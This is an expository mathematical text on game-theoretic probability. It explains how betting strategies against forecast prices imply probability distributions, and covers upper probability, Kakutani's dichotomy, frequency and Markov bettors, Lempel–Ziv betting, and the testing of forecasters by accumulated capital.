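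The *upper probability* of a set E of infinite sequences is the upper price of a promise to pay 1 if E happens. Here, that is the least initial capital from which a prudent strategy can reach 1 on every sequence in E. The *lower probability* of E is 1 minus the upper probability of its complement. Both definitions apply to any set of sequences, Borel or not. In *Game-Theoretic Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Finite-State Uncertain Processes*, T'Joens, De Bock and de Cooman (2020) likewise define upper prices for payoffs without requiring measurability, which they consider an advantage. In their setting, the upper prices of limits of payoffs that each depend on finitely many rounds determine the upper prices of all other payoffs.

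With a constant price, or any rule that gives a price after every string, upper probability agrees with the measure-theoretic extension of P on every Borel set E. Vovk credits this result to his 2001 book with Shafer and the case of probability zero to Ville. Given a list of strings that covers E, Skeptic can buy a promise on each of them for their total probability, so the upper probability is no higher than the measure. By Ville's inequality, no strategy that starts with less than the measure of E can reach 1 on all of E, so the upper probability is no lower either. The same argument applies to the complement of E, so the lower probability also agrees with the measure.

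Suppose instead that Skeptic had to choose a strategy that stops after a fixed number of tosses. To be sure of having 1 whenever the proportion of heads converges, he would need 1 on every string, since any string can be continued so that the proportion converges. The upper probability of convergence would then be 1. The same reasoning gives its complement an upper probability of 1, so the lower probability of convergence would be 0. Finite additivity allowed this same range. If Skeptic may keep playing, the upper and lower probabilities are both 1. For some sets the two differ even in unlimited play, but the known examples use the axiom of choice.

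### Forecasts without a rule

Vovk's 2009 theorem covers a Forecaster who may announce any price from 0 to 1 in each round without following a rule. An event is now a set of sequences of forecasts and outcomes, and there is no single P to extend. Vovk compares two definitions of an event's upper probability. The game-theoretic upper probability is the least starting capital from which Skeptic can reach 1 whenever the event happens, whatever Forecaster announces. The measure-theoretic upper probability is the highest probability that any forecasting system gives the event when the system generates both the forecasts and the outcomes.

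For example, consider the event that the first forecast is at most 0.1 and the first toss is heads. The highest probability that a forecasting system can give this event is 0.1. Skeptic can also start with 0.1 and have at least 1 if the event happens. He buys one ticket if the forecast is at most 0.1 and doesn't bet otherwise.

These upper probabilities do not form a measure. The event that the first forecast is exactly 0.3 has an upper probability of 1, and so does its complement, because some forecasting systems begin with 0.3 and others don't.

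Vovk proves that the two definitions agree on all *analytic sets*, a class that includes the Borel sets. Ville's inequality, applied to each forecasting system, shows that the measure-theoretic value can't be higher. To prove that it can't be lower, he starts with closed events, whose failure always shows up after finitely many rounds. He works backward from round n, choosing at each round the forecast that makes the event most probable. A compactness argument gives a limiting forecasting system as n grows, and a theorem of Gustave Choquet extends the result to analytic sets.

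The theorem shows that strategies exist but does not provide good ones. It yields a betting strategy from the usual strong law of large numbers that Vovk describes as very complex, although much simpler strategies achieve the same thing. He leaves open how far the equality extends beyond finitely many outcomes.

### When the ratio has no limit

Skeptic's capital Q(s)/P(s) compares two distributions on finite strings. If we extend both to infinite sequences, we might hope that this ratio tends to a *density*, which gives a final capital for each infinite sequence. We could then recover Q by computing the probability Q(E) of any event E as the average final capital under P, with sequences outside E counting as zero.

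This fails even for simple bets. Suppose the price of heads is 1/2 on every toss, and let Q be the distribution of independent tosses with probability 0.6 of heads. After h heads and t tails, Skeptic's capital is 1.2ʰ × 0.8ᵗ, which is positive and finite at every length. After 1,000 tosses, the capital is about 560 million if 600 were heads and about 1.4 billionths if 500 were.

With probability 1, the proportion of heads converges to 0.5 and his capital tends to 0 under P, while under Q the proportion converges to 0.6 and his capital tends to infinity. After 1,000 tosses, the probability that he has at least his initial capital is about 0.0007 under P and 0.9993 under Q. His average capital under P is still 1 at every length, because he wins enormous amounts on a few very improbable strings. A density that is zero with probability 1 can't have an average of 1, so Q has no density with respect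 to P. The correspondence between strategies and consistent families still holds, because it uses the ratio only at finite lengths.

If the forecasts approach the price quickly enough, a density does exist. Suppose the tosses are independent under both distributions, with probabilities pₙ and qₙ of heads on toss n, all at least some fixed distance from 0 and 1. Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948 that if the sum of (pₙ − qₙ)² is finite, the two distributions give probability zero to exactly the same events, and if it is infinite, some event has probability 1 under one distribution and 0 under the other.

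To see where the squares come from, let B be the sum of √(P(s)Q(s)) over all strings s of length n. B is 1 if the two distributions are the same and close to 0 if they barely overlap. If K is Skeptic's capital, B is also the average of √K under P and of 1/√K under Q. By Markov's inequality, the probability under P that Skeptic has at least c is no more than B/√c, and the probability under Q that he has at most c is no more than B√c. So as B tends to 0, his capital is very likely to be very small under P and very large under Q.

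For independent tosses, B is a product with one factor for each toss. At a price of 1/2 and a forecast of 1/2 + δ, the factor is about 1 − δ²/2 when δ is small. The product stays above some positive number if the sum of δ² over all tosses is finite, and otherwise it tends to 0.

The following table compares three sequences of forecasts after a million tosses at a price of 1/2.

| Forecast for toss n | Sum of squared differences | B | Expected log capital under Q |
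|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 + 1/(4n) | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| 1/2 + 1/(4√n) | 0.90 | 0.63 | 1.81 |
| 0.6 | 10,000 | below 10⁻²²⁰⁰ | about 20,100 |

In the first row the squares are 1/(16n²), and their sum never exceeds 0.103. Under either distribution, Skeptic's capital converges with probability 1 to a positive, finite amount, which is the density. His expected log capital under Q stays near 0.21 however long he plays.

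In the second row the squares are 1/(16n). Their sum grows without limit, so Q has no density with respect to P, even though these forecasts also approach the price. P and Q separate extremely slowly. B takes about two billion tosses to fall to one half, and an expected log capital of 1.81 after a million tosses corresponds to only about six times the initial capital. In any game of realistic length, a Skeptic with these forecasts would have little chance to show that his distribution eventually separates from the prices.

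For computable forecasts, Kakutani's division also applies to individual sequences. Bienvenu and Merkle report Vovk's theorem that if the sum of squared differences is finite, the two measures have the same Martin-Löf random sequences. If the sum is infinite, no sequence is Martin-Löf random under both.

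## Particular strategies, their distributions and their growth

### Betting a fixed fraction

One simple way to bet is to risk the same fraction of one's capital on every toss. Suppose Skeptic always buys M = αK tickets. His implied forecast is then p = ρ + ρ(1 − ρ)α after every string. If s contains h heads and t tails,

Q(s) = pʰ(1 − p)ᵗ,  K(s) = (p/ρ)ʰ × ((1 − p)/(1 − ρ))ᵗ.

His distribution is that of independent tosses with probability p of heads. Let n = h + t, and let f = h/n be the observed frequency of heads. Taking logarithms gives

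log K = n[D(f‖ρ) − D(f‖p)],

where D(f‖ρ) = f log(f/ρ) + (1 − f) log((1 − f)/(1 − ρ)) is the relative entropy for a single toss. Skeptic makes money if the observed frequency is closer, in relative entropy, to his forecast than to the price.

Suppose the price of a bet on heads that returns 1 is 1/2, and a bettor with initial capital 1 always bets according to a forecast of 0.6 for heads. Each head multiplies his capital by 1.2 and each tail multiplies it by 0.8. After 100 tosses with 60 heads he has 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5, while with 50 heads he has about 0.13. He breaks even when the frequency of heads is about 0.5503, so his capital is unbounded if the frequency exceeds 0.56 infinitely often.

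Shafer and Vovk prove the law of large numbers with bettors of this kind. They divide Skeptic's capital among infinitely many accounts, each with its own fixed forecast, and choose forecasts that approach 1/2 from above and below. If the frequency of heads fails to converge to 1/2, the capital in at least one account grows exponentially along an infinite subsequence of the tosses.

### Betting by the running frequency

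A Skeptic who doesn't know which p to use can learn it as he plays. After h heads and t tails, he forecasts heads with probability

q(s) = (h + a)/(h + t + a + b),

as if he had seen a heads and b tails before the game began. With a = b = 1, his first forecast is 1/2, and it rises to 2/3 if the first toss is heads. The string 110 then has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. In general the numerators multiply to h! t! and the denominators to (n + 1)!, so

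Q(s) = h! t!/(n + 1)!.

This is the *beta-binomial distribution* with a uniform prior. The integral of pʰ(1 − p)ᵗ over p from 0 to 1 has the same value, so Q is the plain average of all the fixed-forecast distributions. Other values of a and b give weighted averages.

Let C(n, h) = n!/(h!(n − h)!) be the number of strings of length n with h heads. At a price of 1/2, the frequency bettor's capital is 2ⁿ/((n + 1)C(n, h)). The table compares his capital after 100 tosses with that of the bettor who always forecasts 0.6 and with what the best fixed forecast in hindsight would have earned.

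| Heads in 100 tosses | Fixed forecast of 0.6 | Frequency bettor | Best fixed forecast in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.002 | 0.91 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 60 | 7.5 | 0.91 | 7.5 |
| 70 | 432 | 427 | 3,745 |

The frequency bettor makes a profit on 100 tosses only if at least 61 or at most 39 are heads, because finding out which side the coin favors costs him money.

We can calculate that cost with Stirling's formula, which gives

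C(n, h) ≈ 1/[√(2πnf(1 − f)) × fʰ(1 − f)ᵗ].

Substituting this into K = Q/P, for any price ρ, and taking logarithms gives

log K ≈ nD(f‖ρ) − ½ log n + ½ log(2πf(1 − f)).

The first term is the log capital of the best fixed forecast in hindsight, and the second is the log capital lost by not knowing that forecast in advance. The third stays bounded as long as f stays away from 0 and 1. For 60 heads in 100 tosses at a price of 1/2, the terms sum to 2.01 − 2.30 + 0.21 = −0.08, and the exact value is −0.09. Kumon and colleagues derive the formula for all positive a and b, and show that a and b affect only the bounded term.

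The uniform prior falls further behind the best fixed forecast when the proportion of heads is near 0 or 1. If all 100 tosses are heads, the best fixed forecast ends with 2¹⁰⁰ and the frequency bettor with 2¹⁰⁰/101. Setting a = b = 1/2, known as the Krichevsky–Trofimov strategy, reduces this factor from 101 to about 18, but raises the factor at 60 heads from about 8 to about 13. According to *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024), the strategy's worst-case shortfall grows at the best possible rate. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) shows that, at even odds, the strategy's log K is at least S²/(2n) − ½ log n − 1 on every sequence, where S is the number of heads minus the number of tails.

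Kumon and colleagues also compare the frequency bettor with someone who learns the total number of heads in advance, but not their order. This person divides his capital equally among the C(n, h) possible strings. Whatever the price of the bets, he ends with exactly n + 1 times as much as the frequency bettor with a uniform prior. This factor is large for a short game but small compared with exponential growth.

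Two numerical examples from Kumon and colleagues show how much the prior can matter. Over 500 days from January 2000, the opening price of the Nikkei 225 stock index rose 221 times. At a price of 1/2, a Skeptic who starts with 1 ends with 1.6 under the uniform prior and 5.9 under the prior with a = b = 100. The second prior keeps the forecasts close to 1/2, which is near the observed frequency of 0.442, so he loses less on extreme forecasts. Of the first 500 decimal digits of π, 239 are 5 or more. A Skeptic who bets on these with the uniform prior is left with 0.09, while with a = b = 100 he keeps about 0.75. Kumon and colleagues consider the best choice of prior a difficult problem.

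### The law of large numbers

If tosses are independent and each is heads with probability f, the probability of exactly h heads in n tosses is C(n, h)fʰ(1 − f)ᵗ, which is at most 1. The frequency bettor's capital with a uniform prior therefore satisfies

K ≥ exp(nD(f‖ρ))/(n + 1)

on every string. Combining this with the standard inequality D(f‖ρ) ≥ 2(f − ρ)², we find that if his capital never exceeds some number C, then

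|f − ρ| ≤ √[(log C + log(n + 1))/(2n)] for every n.

The right-hand side tends to zero at the rate √(log n/n). The proof uses only the arithmetic of the bets, so it holds however Reality chooses the outcomes, even if she sees the bets first. For example, Reality can keep Skeptic's capital from ever exceeding 20 only if she keeps the frequency within 0.025 of the price after 10,000 tosses and within 0.003 after a million.

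Reality can satisfy this condition, and Skeptic may then lose money. If the price is always 1/2 and exactly half of the n tosses are heads, his capital is about 1.25/√n. The bound implies only that Reality can't violate the law of large numbers without letting Skeptic grow rich.

Shafer and Vovk say that a prudent strategy *weakly forces* an event if Skeptic's capital is unbounded whenever the event fails, and *forces* it if the capital then tends to infinity. Unbounded capital exceeds every level, but it might fall back in between. Skeptic can turn weak forcing into forcing by saving his winnings. In *A coding theoretic study of homogeneous Markovian predictive games*, Nomura and Fujiwara (2025) have him wait until his capital reaches 2 or more, store everything above 1, and start again with 1. The stored amount never decreases, and if the capital under the original strategy is unbounded,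 he adds to the store infinitely often.

We can get a sharper constant from the approximation D(f‖ρ) ≈ (f − ρ)²/(2ρ(1 − ρ)) for f near ρ. It gives

log K ≈ ½[n(f − ρ)²/(ρ(1 − ρ)) − log n].

If the frequency differs from the price by c√(ρ(1 − ρ) log n/n), the capital behaves like n to the power (c² − 1)/2, so it grows without bound if c stays above 1 and shrinks if c stays below 1. Kumon and Takemura (2005), in *On a simple strategy weakly forcing the strong law of large numbers*, had obtained the rate √(log n/n) with another strategy based on past averages, in a game where Reality's moves need not be heads or tails. Neither strategy needs infinitely many accounts.

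The logarithm in this rate comes from having to learn p, and a prior that puts enough weight very close to the price can reduce it. *Eventually LIL Regret* (Agrawal and Ramdas, 2025) analyzes such a prior, which Herbert Robbins introduced in the 1960s, for a related family of bets that also covers unbounded outcomes. On every sequence where the mixed capital stays finite, its logarithm eventually trails that of the best member of the family by only order log log n. On other sequences the shortfall can be much larger. The corresponding limit on the frequency is the *law of the iterated logarithm*. Under P, deviations from ρ keep returning to about √(2ρ(1 − ρ) log log n/n) but exceed it by any fixed percentage only finitely often. For a fair coin after a million tosses, this formula gives 0.0011, compared with 0.0019 for the frequency bettor's threshold.

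### Betting by the last outcome

The frequency bettor loses money on the sequence 101010…, which Bienvenu and colleagues use to explain von Mises's second requirement. He doesn't bet when heads and tails are tied. The next toss is heads, which puts heads ahead by one, so he bets on heads and loses when tails follows. After 20 tosses he has 2²⁰/(21 × 184,756), or about 0.27.

Takeuchi and colleagues therefore let Skeptic keep two records, one of the tosses that follow heads and one of the tosses that follow tails. Let n₁₀ be the number of times that heads has been followed by tails, and define n₁₁, n₀₁ and n₀₀ in the same way. With uniform priors, his forecast is

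(n₁₁ + 1)/(n₁₁ + n₁₀ + 2) after heads, and (n₀₁ + 1)/(n₀₁ + n₀₀ + 2) after tails.

He doesn't bet on the first toss. The implied distribution describes a *Markov chain*, in which the probability of heads depends only on the last outcome, with two unknown transition probabilities. If P(x₁) is the price of the first outcome, then

Q(s) = P(x₁) × [n₁₁! n₁₀!/(n₁₁ + n₁₀ + 1)!] × [n₀₁! n₀₀!/(n₀₁ + n₀₀ + 1)!].

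In 20 alternating tosses that begin with heads, tails follows heads 10 times and heads follows tails 9 times. At a price of 1/2, his final capital is (2¹⁰/11) × (2⁹/10), or about 4,766.

| Alternating tosses | Frequency bettor | Last-outcome bettor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 17.1 |
| 20 | 0.27 | 4,766 |

In effect he plays the frequency strategy on two separate sequences and multiplies the results. If r₁ is the frequency of heads after heads and r₀ the frequency of heads after tails, then

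log K = nf D(r₁‖ρ) + n(1 − f)D(r₀‖ρ) − O(log n),

where O(log n) stands for a cost that is at most a constant multiple of log n. Apart from such costs, he gains n[f D(r₁‖f) + (1 − f)D(r₀‖f)] more than the frequency bettor. This is never negative, and it is zero only if heads is equally frequent after heads and after tails.

The same construction can base each bet on the last k outcomes, with a separate record for each of the 2ᵏ strings of length k. Takeuchi and colleagues show that increasing k never lowers the leading term of the log capital on any sequence, though it increases the loss from learning.

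### Dividing capital among strategies

Skeptic need not decide in advance which of these strategies to use. He can put a share wᵢ of his initial capital in account i and run a different prudent strategy in each. Let Kᵢ be the capital process that strategy i produces from 1. His total capital is K = Σ wᵢKᵢ, and multiplying by P gives

Q(s) = Σ wᵢQᵢ(s).

So dividing money among strategies averages their distributions, with the same weights. The share of his wealth in account i after the string s is

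wᵢKᵢ(s)/K(s) = wᵢQᵢ(s)/Q(s).

This is Bayes's rule. If wᵢ is the prior probability that Qᵢ is the right distribution, the right-hand side is the posterior probability of Qᵢ given s. The prices cancel, so the shares depend only on the distributions and the outcomes. His overall forecast for the next toss is the average of the accounts' forecasts, weighted by their current shares.

Suppose he gives half his money to the frequency bettor and half to the last-outcome bettor, and never moves money between the two accounts. After 20 alternating tosses he has about 2,383 times his starting money. The last-outcome account has grown by a factor of 4,766 and holds 99.99% of the total, while the frequency account has lost almost three quarters of its money.

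Since no account can be negative, K ≥ wᵢKᵢ, so log K is never more than log(1/wᵢ) below the log capital of strategy i, however long the game lasts. If a strategy's weight is one in a thousand, Skeptic always has at least a thousandth of that strategy's capital, even if the strategy eventually multiplies its money by billions.

The frequency bettor is a mixture of this kind, with infinitely many fixed forecasts in place of separate accounts. After h heads and t tails, its wealth is spread over the forecasts p in proportion to pʰ(1 − p)ᵗ, which is a beta distribution. *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024) proves for a kind of statistical test that averaging the capital of such bettors gives the same result as betting by the posterior mean. It adds that the weights must stay fixed throughout the test. If Skeptic changed them afterwards to favor whichever account had done best, his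 calculated capital would include money he never had.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, found the same pattern in a simulated market. They gave 100 traders equal wealth and fixed beliefs drawn at random between 0 and 1, and had each bet by Kelly's rule. After the event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, the distribution of wealth over beliefs matched the beta posterior almost exactly, with its peak near 2/3. The traders bet against each other, so the price was the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs. It changed from round to round as a single Bayesian's forecast would, even though each trader's belief stayed fixed.

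The traders' wealth was more evenly spread when each bet only a fifth of the amount that Kelly's rule recommends. Such a trader bets as if his probability were four fifths of the way from the one he actually holds to the market price. To apply Bayes's rule to his wealth, we have to use the forecasts his bets imply rather than the ones he would state.

### Patterns of every length

In their 2008 paper, Takeuchi and colleagues put half of Skeptic's initial capital into accounts for Markov strategies of every order k = 1, 2, 3, … and the other half into accounts for *block strategies* of every length. A block strategy of length 2 divides the tosses into consecutive pairs and learns how often each of 11, 10, 01 and 00 occurs. The block strategy of length 1 is the frequency bettor.

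Block strategies can do better than Markov strategies if a pattern depends on where the blocks start. Suppose Reality writes every outcome of a fair coin twice, as in 11 00 00 11. The first outcome of each pair determines the second, so at even odds the block strategy of length 2 approximately doubles its money every two tosses. The last-outcome bettor can exploit only the fact that an outcome repeats three quarters of the time, so he needs about 5.3 tosses to double his money. When pattern frequencies don't depend on the starting point, the Markov strategy of order k − 1 does at least as well as the block strategy of length k, apart from lower-order terms.

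To state how fast the whole mixture grows, Takeuchi and colleagues assume for once that Reality's moves are random. They take a sequence that is *stationary*, meaning that the probability of a pattern doesn't change over time, and *ergodic*, which ensures that each pattern's long-run frequency equals its probability. The *entropy* of the first k tosses is Hₖ = −Σ Q(s) log₂ Q(s), summed over the strings of length k, and the *entropy rate* H is the limit of Hₖ/k. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a sequence that the past determines completely. At a price of 1/2, they find that with probability 1

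(1/n) log₂ K → 1 − H.

The block strategy of length k grows at the rate 1 − Hₖ/k, which approaches 1 − H as k increases. The mixture's capital is always at least a constant fraction of each account's, and the constant doesn't affect the growth rate because its logarithm divided by n tends to 0. The highest possible expected log₂ capital is n − Hₙ, which a bettor who knew the true distribution would attain. The mixture therefore achieves the best growth rate without using the true distribution. For a coin that repeats its last outcome with probability 0.8, the entropy rate H is 0.72, so in the long run capital doubles about every 3.6 tosses.

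The mixture does not grow exponentially on every predictable sequence. If we write the whole numbers in binary one after another (1 10 11 100 101 and so on), every string of a given length turns up equally often in the long run, so each account has a growth rate of zero, although a simple program can predict every toss. Takeuchi and colleagues conclude that the mixture can exploit any deviation from independent tosses, which is too strong if it means exponential growth on all such sequences. Von Mises had the same objection to proposals by Copeland (1928), Reichenbach (1932) and Popper (1935), which amounted to selecting tosses only by a fixed number of preceding outcomes. Bienvenu and colleagues report that he refused to call a predictable sequence random. Levin's universal semimeasure covers predictable sequences too, but no program can calculate its bets.

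Nomura and Fujiwara replace the infinitely many accounts with one strategy based on *Lempel–Ziv compression*, which cuts a sequence into phrases, each the shortest next string that is not already a phrase. For example, 1010101010101010 becomes 1, 0, 10, 101, 01, 010, 1010. Before each phrase, Skeptic lists every string that could be the next phrase and treats them as equally likely. If he also follows their rule for saving winnings, he becomes infinitely rich unless every finite string appears with the long-run frequency that the prices imply. They prove this for constant prices and for prices that depend in a fixed way on the last few outcomes.

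They also explain why a compression method should make a good betting strategy. The number −log₂ Q(s) is the ideal length, in bits, of a code for s designed for the distribution Q. At even odds,

log₂ K(s) = n − (−log₂ Q(s)),

so Skeptic doubles his capital for every bit that the code saves. The last-outcome bettor's 4,766 after 20 alternating tosses corresponds to a saving of 12.2 bits.

*On Jacob Ziv's Individual-Sequence Approach to Information Theory* (2024) reports that on a single sequence, with no probabilistic assumption, Lempel–Ziv betting at even odds eventually grows as fast as any betting strategy with finite memory. The best growth rate such strategies can reach is 1 minus the sequence's finite-state dimension, according to *Conditional normality and finite-state dimensions revisited*. This dimension plays the role that the entropy rate plays for stationary sequences.

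### Short games

All these growth rates ignore costs that become negligible only in long games. After 20 alternating tosses, the Lempel–Ziv bettor has capital of about 5.8, compared with 4,766 for the last-outcome bettor. The Lempel–Ziv bettor has less because he has to consider far more kinds of pattern and has completed only seven phrases.

Even one unnecessary parameter can greatly reduce a bettor's final capital. In one record of 101 tosses that starts with heads, heads follows 36 of 60 heads and 24 of 40 tails. The frequency of heads is 0.6 after either outcome, so the last outcome gives no useful information. At a price of 1/2, the frequency bettor ends with 1.09 and the last-outcome bettor with 0.22.

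A bettor using a Markov strategy of order k may have to learn 2ᵏ separate frequencies, and learning each one lowers the logarithm of his capital by about half the logarithm of the number of tosses it applies to. Suppose that in 1,029 tosses, each of the 32 strings of five outcomes precedes 32 tosses, half of them heads. The bettor using the order-five strategy ends with about 5 × 10⁻²², while the frequency bettor still has about 0.04. If Skeptic had started with a quarter of his money in the frequency account, he would have at least 0.01 in total, whatever happened to his other accounts.

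Takeuchi and colleagues compare this cost to the penalty that statisticians impose on models with many parameters. They advise shorter blocks when the game is short or Reality's moves stay close to independent tosses. They leave open how best to choose among strategies or adjust their weights during play.

A model can use fewer parameters by letting the number of past outcomes it considers depend on what those outcomes were. For example, it might consider only the last toss if that was heads, but the last three if it was tails. *Context tree weighting*, which *Context Tree Switching* (2011) reviews and extends, averages over all such rules up to a chosen maximum length and over the unknown probabilities within each rule. It uses the Krichevsky–Trofimov forecast for those probabilities and computes the average without going through the rules one by one.

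## Testing a forecaster, and what the recovered probabilities mean

A constant price suits a coin, but a weather forecaster announces a new probability of rain every morning, and anyone who doubts the forecasts can test them by betting. In each round of this game, Forecaster names a price p, strictly between 0 and 1, for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. Skeptic then buys M tickets and, as with a constant price, his bet implies the forecast

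q = p + p(1 − p)M/K.

### Capital as a difference of scores

Rain multiplies Skeptic's capital by q/p, and a dry day multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p). After any number of rounds, his capital is therefore the probability his forecasts gave to the actual outcomes, multiplied together, divided by the same product for Forecaster. Here are three rounds:

| Round | Price p | Implied forecast q | Tickets M | Outcome | Factor | Capital |
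|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1 (rain) | 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 (dry) | 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 | 2.08 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.67 | 1 (rain) | 0.7/0.5 = 1.40 | 2.92 |

A common way to grade a forecaster is the *log score*, the sum over all rounds of the logarithm of the probability he gave to what happened. Skeptic's forecasts score log 0.5 + log 0.5 + log 0.7 = −1.74, and Forecaster's score log 0.3 + log 0.4 + log 0.5 = −2.81. The difference is 1.07, which is the logarithm of 2.92. So Skeptic makes money exactly when his implied forecasts have the better log score. If Forecaster had instead bet by his own probabilities at prices equal to Skeptic's forecasts, he would have ended with 1/2.92, or about 0.34.

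In *Prequential probability: principles and properties* (1999), Vovk and the statistician Philip Dawid call the capital process in this game a *farthingale*. It satisfies the same fairness equation as a martingale, but the prices come from Forecaster's announcements during play rather than from a distribution fixed beforehand. They note that every positive farthingale starting from 1 is a running product of such ratios.

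Skeptic can do well without knowing much about the weather. Suppose he always buys K/10 tickets, whatever the price. His implied forecast is then p + 0.1p(1 − p), so he assumes only that Forecaster's prices are slightly low. Suppose Forecaster says 0.2 on 500 days, of which 150 are rainy, and 0.4 on another 500, of which 250 are rainy. Skeptic's implied forecasts are 0.216 and 0.424, which are also too low but closer than Forecaster's prices to the actual frequencies of 0.3 and 0.5. If he starts with 1, he ends with about 6,900.

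### Only the announced prices count

We calculated the 6,900 from the prices, the outcomes and Skeptic's bets. We didn't need to know how Forecaster arrived at his prices or what he would have forecast if the weather had been different. Dawid's *prequential principle*, which he proposed for any test of a forecaster, is that the test should use only the forecasts actually issued and the outcomes, and ignore the strategy (if any) that produced the forecasts.

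Many standard tests violate the principle. Suppose two forecasters both start with 0.5. From the second day on, the first says 0.8 after a rainy day and 0.2 after a dry one, while the second always says 0.8. If it rains for nine days and is dry on the tenth, they issue the same ten forecasts. One test computes the probability of nine or more rainy days out of ten under each forecaster's rule, which is 0.13 for the first and 0.29 for the second. These probabilities differ only because the forecasters would have said different things after a dry day, and no forecast in the record followed one. Dawid and Vovk give an example with continuous outcomes in which two forecasters issue identical forecasts on the same data but get significance levels of 0.00027 and 0.023.

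A Skeptic who made the same bets against both forecasters would have the same capital against both, and the interpretation of that capital doesn't depend on their rules either. Suppose Reality draws each outcome with the probability that Forecaster has just announced, which Dawid and Vovk call collusion. Then, by Ville's inequality, the probability that Skeptic's capital ever reaches C is at most 1/C, whatever rule Forecaster follows. The bound holds even if Forecaster uses information from outside the game, such as satellite pictures, as long as Reality keeps to the announced probabilities. Dawid and Vovk suggest reporting 1 divided by Skeptic's highest capital as a measure of disagreement between forecasts and outcomes, with small values counting against the forecasts. After the three rounds above it is 0.34, which is too large to count much against them.

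Vovk proved in 2009 that the betting and measure-theoretic versions of upper probability are equal in this game. He relates the game to ordinary statistics by saying that rejecting the issued forecasts means rejecting every forecasting system that could have produced them. A single run of bets can therefore discredit a very large set of distributions.

### What a record of bets leaves out

Skeptic's bets on a single sequence reveal only part of his distribution. The table above gives three of the seven forecasts needed to specify a distribution on three tosses. Those three determine the probability of the record 101, which is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.175. This is about 2.92 times the probability given by Forecaster's prices, 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06.

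They don't determine much else. Skeptic's probability of rain on the second day could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, because we don't know what he would have forecast after a dry first day. For the third day the range is 0.175 to 0.925.

A distribution on ten tosses contains 1,023 forecasts, and in ten rounds we observe 10 of them. In thirty rounds we observe 30 of more than a billion. Vovk (2024), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, makes the same count for a forecaster who has to announce a whole distribution in advance, and considers this requirement unrealistic when there are many rounds.

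A complete plan for Skeptic must also specify how he bets at each price Forecaster might announce. Dawid and Vovk note that Skeptic's forecasts form a joint distribution if they depend only on earlier outcomes. The bettor who always buys K/10 tickets has no such distribution, because after the same run of weather he forecasts 0.216 if Forecaster says 0.2 and 0.424 if Forecaster says 0.4.

The person betting may have no plan for later bets. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, describe a research group that tests a hypothesis on one batch of data, say from a clinical trial, and reports the factor by which its bet multiplied its money. Another group finds the result promising and designs a new bet for a new batch. Multiplying the two factors gives a valid measure of the evidence so far, because the second bet was fair when the second group made it. But no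 one decided whether to run a second study, or what to bet in it, if the first batch had come out differently. The evidence can therefore be measured in full even though the bets specify only parts of the probability distribution it would favor.

### The implied alternative

From a complete strategy and a price rule P, we can recover the full distribution Q, which Shafer regards as the bettor's implicit alternative hypothesis. We can then calculate, before seeing any outcomes, how well the test would do if Q were true. Suppose Skeptic bets using a forecast of 0.6 when the price is 0.5. If 0.6 is right, his expected log capital grows by 0.020 per toss, which corresponds to a final capital of about 1.2 after ten tosses and 7.5 after a hundred. A ten-toss test is therefore hardly worth running, even for someone sure that 0.6 is right.

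If Skeptic does become rich, the outcomes were much more probable under Q than under P, but we need not adopt Q. Chugg and colleagues take an example from Ryabko and Monarev, who ran the output of standard random number generators through ordinary compression programs such as zip and found that it shrank. At even odds, as with the Lempel–Ziv bettor, every bit saved doubles Skeptic's capital. If zip shortens 1,000 bits to 950, he has 2⁵⁰ times his starting money, and we can reject the hypothesis of fair coin tosses. But no one would conclude that the generator draws its bits from the distribution implied by zip. That distribution is a by-product of a program for saving disk space, and it was useful here because the program happened to detect a pattern in the output. Chugg and colleagues call such alternatives instrumentally useful, as opposed to hypotheses about how the world is.

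They also caution that low capital doesn't by itself show that the forecaster is good. A Skeptic who never bets keeps a capital of 1 however bad the prices are, and one who bets on the wrong side loses money even against a terrible forecaster. Low capital favors P over the Q that Skeptic bet by, but it supports P itself only to the extent that Q was a serious alternative.

### Whether the bettor believes it

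A Bayesian in de Finetti's tradition has a probability distribution over future outcomes and, in the textbook case, conditions it on each outcome as it arrives. Every prudent strategy against a fixed price rule implies forecasts of this kind. We can therefore describe any prudent bettor as a Bayesian who believes Q and bets by Kelly's rule. Because this description always fits, there is good reason not to read too much into it. It fits even someone who chose all his stakes at random before play began, as long as none exceeded the prudent limits.

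Shafer separates two ways of connecting probabilities with betting. A person can offer to bet at certain odds, which expresses a belief, or he can judge that no strategy will multiply the capital it risks by a large factor at those odds. On the second reading, Skeptic bets to test the prices and needs no belief of his own. He can choose his bets on a hunch or a whim and stake trivial amounts. His success counts against the prices because he committed to each bet before seeing the outcome.

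Three bettors all believe that the probability of heads is 0.6. The first uses Kelly's rule, the second is more cautious and stakes half as much, and the third wants the highest expected amount of money.

| Bettor | Share staked at price 0.5 | Implied forecast | Share staked at price 0.2 | Implied forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly's rule | 20% | 0.60 | 50% | 0.60 |
| Half of Kelly's stake | 10% | 0.55 | 25% | 0.40 |
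| Highest expected money | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The implied forecast equals the bettor's belief only in the first row. In the third row, the implied forecast is certainty, although this bettor expects to lose four times in ten.

Varying the price helps separate a bettor's belief from his appetite for risk. The cautious bettor's implied forecast moves from 0.55 to 0.40 when the price drops, and no fixed belief combined with Kelly's rule could produce both numbers. All three bettors stop betting when the price reaches 0.6. The price at which a person wants neither to buy nor to sell is thus a better guide to his belief than the size of his stakes at some other price, which also depends on his appetite for risk.

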